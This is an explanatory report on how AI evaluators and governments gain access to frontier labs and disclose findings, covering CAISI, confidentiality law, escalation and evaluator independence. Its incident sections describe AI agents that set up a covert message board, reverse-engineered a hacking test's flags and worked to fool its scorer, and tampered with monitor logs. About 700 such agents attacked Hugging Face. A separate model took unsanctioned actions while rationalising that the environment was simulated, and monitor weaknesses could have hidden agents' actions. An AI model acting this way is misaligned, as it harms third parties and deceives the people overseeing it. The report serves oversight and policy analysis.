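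Administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. According to the Hindustan Times article, some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The same officials had thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

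This halt is hard to blame on the labs. OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power, and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had already had o1 evaluated by the government, with published results, so it evidently didn't consider working with CAISI too risky. It may have had other motives, since a lab might prefer a civilian agency it knows to a security agency that could delay its next launch.

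The government finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress had begun to ask why CAISI's reports had stopped.

### CAISI since September 2026

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order explains the wording of CAISI's new name. It left the existing legal definition of AI in place for the time being.

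A change in who CAISI's staff report to could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

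CAISI was poorly placed to resist such pressure. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and in November the head of NIST was still serving as acting director. A temporary director with another agency to run would find it hard to insist on publishing a report that the White House disliked.

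Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including how companies report breaches and hacks. CAISI could gain or lose responsibilities as a result.

Congress could give CAISI some protection by writing its role into law. A House bill from July, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have done this and raised CAISI's annual funding to $20 million, Transformer reported. The bill also called for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST.

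CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments but not all of its work, so the Associated Press's statement on 8 November that it had stopped publishing research was too broad. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for risks in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on draft guidance about uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model's help and without it.

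Outsiders can still learn a lot about how the government thinks people should test models. Other evaluators can criticise the methods and use the better ones. But a customer who wants to know whether a particular model would help someone make a poison needs the test results.

### Who in government can see the findings

Many more people can see CAISI's findings than one would guess from the public record. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from across government who regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. When the government gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it also expected the center to work with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

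The June order also involves other agencies. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can share information about software weaknesses. The Treasury is also to develop classified cyber tests with the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director's office, which will presumably want to see the scores.

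NIST says CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation for procurement. Using the results in purchasing is sensible, but it gives labs another reason to care about them, because a poor score could lose them a sale.

Some agencies may still not see every result. CAISI's partners may require that only a few people see their results, and classified results go only to people with the right clearance and a need to know. A finding could therefore reach a cyber specialist at one agency but not an official at another who is about to buy the model.

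### The law that keeps results closed

Anyone can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act's fourth exemption lets the government withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information it obtained from others. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab's internal documents would easily qualify. The June order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for the models companies share, which strengthens the labs' argument that they had such a promise.

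It is less clear whether CAISI's own test scores count as information obtained from a company. Courts have generally held that information the government produced itself doesn't count, unless releasing it would reveal what the company supplied. A lab could argue that disclosing an unreleased model's score would do that. The argument would be weaker for a model that anyone can use, because outsiders can already measure much of what it does.

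A separate law on cooperative research agreements, or CRADAs, could close that gap. Federal laboratories use these contracts to do research with companies. The law forbids the government from disclosing a partner's confidential commercial information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. Five years is a very long time for a frontier model, so a result withheld that long would mostly be of historical interest.

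It is uncertain whether this applies to the labs. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and the May 2026 ones only "agreements". NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, by contrast, describes an agreement with a nonprofit as a CRADA. This wording suggests that the lab agreements aren't CRADAs, but confirming that would require their texts, because a document's title doesn't settle its legal status.

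Other rules may also apply. Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their jobs and go to prison, so an official who is unsure whether a fact is a trade secret has a strong reason to leave it out. The Act's fifth exemption protects advice and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, but usually not the facts in the same document. Its first exemption protects properly classified information, which may include a model's score when the government tests it on classified questions.

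The Freedom of Information Act doesn't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask for results that a journalist couldn't get. But the committee might have to read them in private and might not be able to tell voters what it found.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Labs give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards and discuss weaknesses with its staff, although no law requires it. They would probably share less if they expected every conversation to appear in a report. Publishing some findings would also help attackers. A software weakness is safer to publish after it is fixed, but a description of a model's skill with a nuclear problem might be dangerous no matter how long the government waited.

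These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but not every result. The UK institute named GPT-6 Astra in an unfavourable report in September 2026, and by October it was testing the latest generation of models again. One case can't prove that publishing doesn't harm cooperation, especially since the report was about simulated behaviour rather than a company secret. Still, anyone who wants CAISI to publish nothing has to explain why it needs so much more secrecy than its British partner, which tests many of the same companies.

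The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the results. The comparison works well for DeepSeek's models, because officials can test a published model much as they would a car that is already on sale. It works less well for a model that exists only on a lab's computers. CAISI needs the lab's voluntary cooperation to test that model, which crash testers don't usually need from carmakers, and the lab can ask for confidentiality in return.

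But secrecy keeps the public from knowing what testing achieved, even when CAISI does its job well. Suppose CAISI tests a model and the lab releases it two weeks later. CAISI may have found nothing, found a danger that the lab then fixed, or given a warning that the lab ignored. The release would look the same from outside in all three cases. If CAISI had raised a serious concern, a brief statement of that fact, and of whether the lab had dealt with it, would help the public a great deal without revealing a method.

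In mid-2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions, although an outsider might reasonably have assumed that government tests had led to them. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but advisers, cabinet members and business leaders whom the president listened to apparently had much more influence over the decision.

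OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses credited to the UK institute and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have found things that the labs couldn't mention because they were classified or because an agreement forbade it. With no public report from CAISI, even experts can't tell whether it missed the weaknesses that the UK institute found or reported them in private.

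## Acting on serious findings: incident investigations, escalation and legal duties

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab acted on a private warning. They learned far more about one failure in July 2026 because the affected company disclosed it first. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had breached its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. It then asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Their 26 August report is the fullest outside account of an incident at a frontier lab.

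### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed the terms of their investigation with OpenAI on 29 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They would answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident and what it planned to fix.

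The investigators had six days on site instead of the planned two, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts (records of what single agents did and wrote). OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the team couldn't use them to tell how many agents stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI added transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, all with raw chains of thought. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

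OpenAI used its broad right to redact to remove many quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The private report for OpenAI quoted over 100 passages, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

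They acknowledged changing some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also wrote that knowing a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because not every weakness can be exploited.

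The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages called Artifactory. Some found they could leave messages there by creating folders and using the messages as folder names. On 8 July one agent set up what became the main message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, so they put an enormous effort into fooling it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the scorer would have accepted the answers anyway.

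Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. One agent found working login details on the open internet and posted them to the board. The next day, the same agent found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files, and hundreds of others then copied the method. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, although their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task.

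Cooperation also let the agents do things one agent could not. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others, and a few "recruiters" pressed other agents to volunteer, choosing those with little time left. An evaluator testing one copy of the same model at a time would not have seen this behavior.

### What the investigators could not check

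The team could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see what had led to the attack.

They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to request data and rely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete and unredacted. To test this, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that their agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. The check would have exposed a large gap in the transcripts, but OpenAI had also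 supplied the copy of the board.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens, so the team left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure. Another summarised an attacker's attempt to plant a harmful change in Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious. The investigators caught no analysis agent lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also thought they could not have done the work in six days without AI help. The counts of agents and messages are fairly solid because the team could check them in several ways, but the accounts of why the agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

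### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and mostly text, while the investigators' is 91 pages. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents.

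The outsiders' most obvious contribution was to show the scale of the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. The outsiders also provided raw reasoning, which let readers see how an agent reacted on finding the board and what it wrote before joining in.

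OpenAI and the outsiders also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal answers, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If the outsiders are right, the agents could already produce the answers and were trying to deceive whoever marked the test. That kind of cheating is more worrying, because a model that works hard to fool an automated scorer might also work hard to fool a monitor.

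Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about whether agents tampered with the logs that its graders and monitors see. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, and all of these cases were small and obvious tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected those logs. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one it gave the investigators. But the investigators believed that a scorer would have read transcripts like theirs, and confirming OpenAI's claims was outside their scope.

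OpenAI's report contains much more about the company's own conduct. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack began the next day. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

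METR had argued in July, as The Decoder reported, that investigators of serious incidents should ask what drove the misbehaviour and how training had produced it. OpenAI looked into this and found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing of this kind. It deserves credit for publishing that finding. But the outsiders' investigation was in effect limited to the agents, and they could not check the finding or OpenAI's claim that its commercial safeguards would have caught the attack, so the public has only OpenAI's word for both.

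### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests that a contractor had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, when staff gathering transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the first search had missed. The outside investigation was therefore useful even before METR had read the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

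Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. For its later assessment, it reran Claude Mythos 5 from points within the transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It published this transcript, so other researchers can test the new explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

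Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the one at OpenAI that summer. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its staff. METR has eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. The Indian Express pointed out that METR's November study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic was a separate project. No findings from the incident inquiry appear to have come out by late November 2026, so the public still depends on Anthropic's account, which has already changed once.

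In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 led to the attack on outside parties that the institute disclosed in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it did for all such tests at the time. The lab and the institute published their analyses together on 23 October. Readers gain from having both, because the incident was embarrassing for the lab, whose model took the actions, and for the institute, which designed the test.

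### When a lab ignores a warning

OpenAI and Anthropic brought METR in to study incidents they had already disclosed. An evaluator is in a harder position when only it and the lab know of a danger. For example, it might find that the lab's internal agents can switch off the controls on its servers, and that the lab keeps using those agents. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements for such a case. The evaluator's agreement with the lab can contain no escalation procedure, or it can let the evaluator go to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body.

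The events at OpenAI show why it helps to name a senior employee. Different staff noticed the message board in May and June, yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand its significance in early July. An evaluator's warning could get lost in the same way as these internal ones. Charnock and colleagues want the named person to be formally accountable for the lab's response, and the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Anthropic has promised something similar on one subject. ETV Bharat reported that after METR's November study, Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what new safety measures it was taking.

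If managers do nothing, the evaluator can go to the board. This normally breaches no confidentiality, because the board is part of the company, and directors can order a pause that a safety officer can't. Charnock and colleagues suggest going to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest procedure published so far, and its last step is the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2026) says the committee also oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face incident. The committee therefore knows the subject well, but an evaluator who thought the review was poor would be complaining to the people who oversaw it.

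Charnock and colleagues propose that, as embedded assessments mature, evaluators could also take especially serious concerns to a government body if nobody else has dealt with them. No published agreement clearly gives a private evaluator this right. The UK institute and CAISI are government bodies, so their governments already have their findings, but neither can stop a release. A minister or another agency would have to act. The EU's AI Office has more power because it is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it.

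The remaining option is to tell the public, which METR's contracts ruled out altogether in 2023. In October 2026 Anthropic could still veto the misalignment review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, though it did neither. The terms for METR's November review were less restrictive. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that freedom to say that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own warning threshold. Under the newest terms, Anthropic has no veto.

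Even under the Hugging Face terms, an evaluator could have published the scope of its work, said that it couldn't share its findings and refused to do any more. Journalists and legislators would then have known to ask questions. But the evaluator would probably have lost its access to that lab and worried other labs, so a right to go public is less useful to an evaluator that can't risk those consequences.

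### Laws that override an NDA

An evaluator's employee could also break the contract and rely on the law for protection. Several laws override an NDA, but most were written for a company's own staff or for people reporting a crime.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to addressing this problem. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from warning the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only the developer's own employees, and only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher who found a danger would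 not be protected, but a lab employee who works on the same risk and hears about the finding probably would be. Evaluators therefore benefit from discussing their results with the lab's safety staff as well as its lawyers.

Two federal rules also protect outsiders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars trade secret claims against anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but a lab might still sue for breach of contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the commission about a possible securities violation. The rule could matter more as Anthropic prepares to sell shares to the public, because a company that hid a serious danger from investors might have misled them. Neither rule helps an evaluator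 who finds a danger that breaks no law, and companies can often legally run dangerous models internally.

European law gives outsiders more protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and their staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Someone who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach doesn't violate an NDA by making it. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But an American evaluator testing an American lab's model in California may find it hard to use these rights.

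In Britain, an agreement between a worker and their employer can't prevent the worker from making a protected disclosure, and a danger to someone's health or safety can be grounds for one even if nobody has broken the law. This could help an employee of the UK institute who thought their managers were suppressing a result, but not if the disclosure was itself a crime, as it could be under the Official Secrets Act.

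None of these laws gives an American evaluator a general right to take findings to a newspaper, so the safest course for METR's staff is still to negotiate the right to publish before they start work.

### Who sees the results of required checks

Legislators have begun to require outside checks, so that a lab can't avoid them by declining to invite evaluators. They have done less to let the public see the results.

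The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Exceptions apply, for instance, if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a report on the model, along with the evaluators' own reports as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office must protect trade secrets. The developer writes a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

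Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies place on the EU market. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so the rules on evaluation may not have covered it, though they did cover GPT-5.6 Sol.

Illinois will go further than the EU in one respect, because its law covers the company as well as its models. Under SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues explain, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with that part of the law. The public will be able to read the framework, but the audit goes first to the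 lab that paid for it, and outsiders will learn only as much as the lab has to publish or hand over. An audit of compliance may also miss a danger that the framework never mentioned. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI could have fully followed a framework that had no rule about message boards.

California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. SB 53 already required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which includes the activity that went wrong at OpenAI. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the public will get a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents.

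The Hugging Face attack may not count as a critical safety incident. No deaths or injuries have been reported. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so the first condition is probably met. Whether the attack meets the second is open to dispute.

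The federal FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who found that a lab's controls had failed would presumably tell the lab and its board committee. If they kept the finding to themselves, the accord would give customers, journalists and other companies, such as Hugging Face, no right to hear about it.

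## Judging from outside how much has been disclosed

Where no law entitles outsiders to an evaluator's findings, they have to rely on what the evaluator publishes. They can't check most of the facts in it, but they can look at how much its authors reveal about their own work. Six questions cover most of this:

- What did the evaluators see?
- What did they ask for and not get?
- Who paid?
- Who could cut the text or stop its publication?
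- What did anyone remove, and did it matter to the conclusions?
- What did the lab do afterwards?

A useful answer to the first question lists the systems, versions and dates. OpenAI promised its four assessors "deep access" in November 2026, ITPro reported, but the phrase could mean almost anything, as Mother Jones pointed out in Goodfire's case. Dates matter because labs keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat it as outdated once those conditions change. Evaluators may also not read everything they receive. The Hugging Face investigators had to leave much of their material to error-prone AI agents.

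Evaluators seldom say much about the requests that labs refuse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reveal these refusals. An independent verification organisation, as several American bills use the term, is a licensed expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. Before testing, the organisation would write down what it wants to find out and what evidence it needs, and it would record any later requests. Its report would then separate what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess because information was missing. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a proper result, so a lab couldn't improve its result by withholding evidence.

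The questions about money and the final say are about what a lab could have done. A lab with a veto may never use it, but readers need to know that it had one. On the last question, an evaluator's retest is much stronger evidence than a lab's announcement that it has fixed everything.

### A private report and a government one

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, separately from their work on the Hugging Face attack. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

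The two groups answered the first question fairly well. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted, and the devices it gave them stayed in the building. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, though OpenAI was already expanding it. Their findings came out on 22 October, so the description was at least three months old when readers saw it.

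CNA doesn't mention any refused requests or say who paid. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but that doesn't show whether Redwood was paid.

Readers can answer the first four questions but not the fifth. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some of their earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing, a few server names or the worst finding. METR and Redwood disclosed this restriction and expect more transparency in future.

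OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. They hadn't verified this. The wording also leaves open whether there were weaknesses elsewhere that OpenAI didn't patch.

In their November 2024 joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes named the model, described their tests in detail and warned that they had had limited time. Taxpayers paid for the work, so the institutes didn't depend on Anthropic for money. But the agreements behind the tests aren't public, so readers can't check what access the institutes were entitled to or whether Anthropic could have cut parts of the report or stopped its publication.

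Readers know that the British institute left out its biology findings, which is more than METR and Redwood could reveal about OpenAI's redactions. But the institute didn't say whether the missing findings would have changed a reader's view of the model.

The institutes gave Anthropic their first findings before the release, but a reader can't tell whether the company changed the model as a result.

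### The argument that access opens the labs

Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They argue that labs have good reasons to keep many facts about safety confidential, and that most outsiders would need an expert to interpret them anyway, so publishing more documents would be of limited help. Other industries handle this by letting independent auditors read confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. If labs will keep these secrets anyway, the public is better off with an auditor's conclusions than with only the lab's.

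METR's study of Anthropic gave the public an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, based on data that no outsider could otherwise have used. Boise State Public Radio reports that the study raised concern about how close the top companies are to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and that some people in the field want new regulation. Legislators can respond to a finding like this without seeing the data behind it.

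Outside questions have also led labs to correct themselves. Anthropic probably looked again at how its training had affected Claude Opus 4's reasoning only because METR asked. Some evaluators have planned for publication from the start. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Six months later, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed four labs in this way.

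Access may help in ways that no single report shows. A lab that expects outside review has a reason to fix problems earlier. Evaluators who work with several labs can notice weaknesses the labs share, although confidentiality rules limit what the evaluators can pass on. Brundage and colleagues add that early voluntary norms tend to shape what later laws can realistically require. If so, METR's agreement with Anthropic matters beyond those two organizations, because legislators can now cite a lab that gave up its veto.

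But Brundage and colleagues mostly describe the auditing they want rather than what existed when they wrote. They propose four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the lowest. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest. METR has had deeper access since then, but even its best work relied on data that Anthropic's own staff had gathered.

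### The argument that access adds a closed layer

Kalkar and colleagues object that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies, which decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and what they may disclose. Such a system can look formally independent while working largely on the developers' terms. They quote another paper that describes an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They worry that embedding evaluators inside labs will make people accept this arrangement as normal.

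Mother Jones makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's four assessors, arguing that in a truly independent investigation, the company would not have the final say on much of what the investigators looked at or set different terms for each of them. OpenAI can tell customers that four respected groups are examining its models, but few customers will find out that one of them, Transluce, can't publish its results on internal models.

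Even a redaction made in good faith can remove the explanation for a risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, The Indian Express reported.

A government can withhold details of its testing even from AI companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration told a handful of companies at a meeting that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. People in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer, because they wouldn't know enough about what they were agreeing to.

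The public can also learn what happens inside a lab through lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will presumably contest that allegation. But a court can order a company to hand over documents that evaluators can only request. If the case goes to trial, the public may learn more about OpenAI from the evidence than from the assessors the company invited.

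The argument is weaker as an explanation of what evaluators have published. If their main effect were to lend labs credibility, METR would not have called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate while the company still had a veto. Some of the controls that critics object to also exist in respected inspection systems. Charnock and colleagues note that countries must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team is similar, though a country that has signed a safeguards agreement can't refuse inspectors altogether.

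The strength of the two arguments also depends on the finding. When a lab lets an evaluator publish something embarrassing, readers have some reason to believe it, because the lab would have preferred to keep it quiet. They have less reason to trust a reassuring conclusion if the evidence stays private, because the lab benefits from that conclusion. The objection therefore applies most strongly to findings such as METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low.

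### Who doesn't get in

Both arguments are about a small group of evaluators, mostly in Britain and the United States. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied evaluators further away, looking at twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes.

Kenya is the network's only African member. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and according to the published reports, the lead institute ran Kenya's tests. The network scored those tests with tools that Singapore and Britain had made. There is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises it joined.

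The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India wasn't a member and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools, so the people most likely to notice the errors had little power to fix them. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this arrangement caused the errors. They also found no record that Canada, a rich country, had run any models, so national income can't fully explain how the roles were divided. Kenya and Canada may each have chosen their roles.

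Money matters more in the individual projects. All twelve depended on grants, credits or other resources that would run out. One of them, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. None of the twelve documented access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to affect a lab's decision to launch. Adan and colleagues found a high degree of independence in only two of the projects. One of these had no outside funding and relied on volunteers, which suggests that independence can be cheap, but neither tested a frontier lab's unreleased model. Work inside a lab can cost far more, as the Hugging Face investigators' heavy use of free OpenAI models suggests.

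Adan and colleagues say an independent evaluator should be able to choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep working as new models come out, and run hostile tests without risking its access. METR doesn't fully meet this high standard at any lab. It is much better funded than the African projects, but it still needs access that only the labs can give.

Evaluators' connections to the labs may be the hardest barrier to measure. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. Many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people they assess. Ryan Greenblatt's work, for example, is useful largely because he has experience inside more than one lab, and Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone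 with a past connection to a lab. But evaluators who agree with a lab about which risks matter are likely to miss the same things the lab does.

Kalkar and colleagues think they already do. Labs, evaluators and most of the American bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has different questions, and rarely has the information it needs from the developer to answer them. In Michigan, the state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data on an algorithm it used. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time. This case supports Kalkar and colleagues' argument, although they have an interest in making it because they all belong to an evaluation foundation that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has chosen as an assessor.

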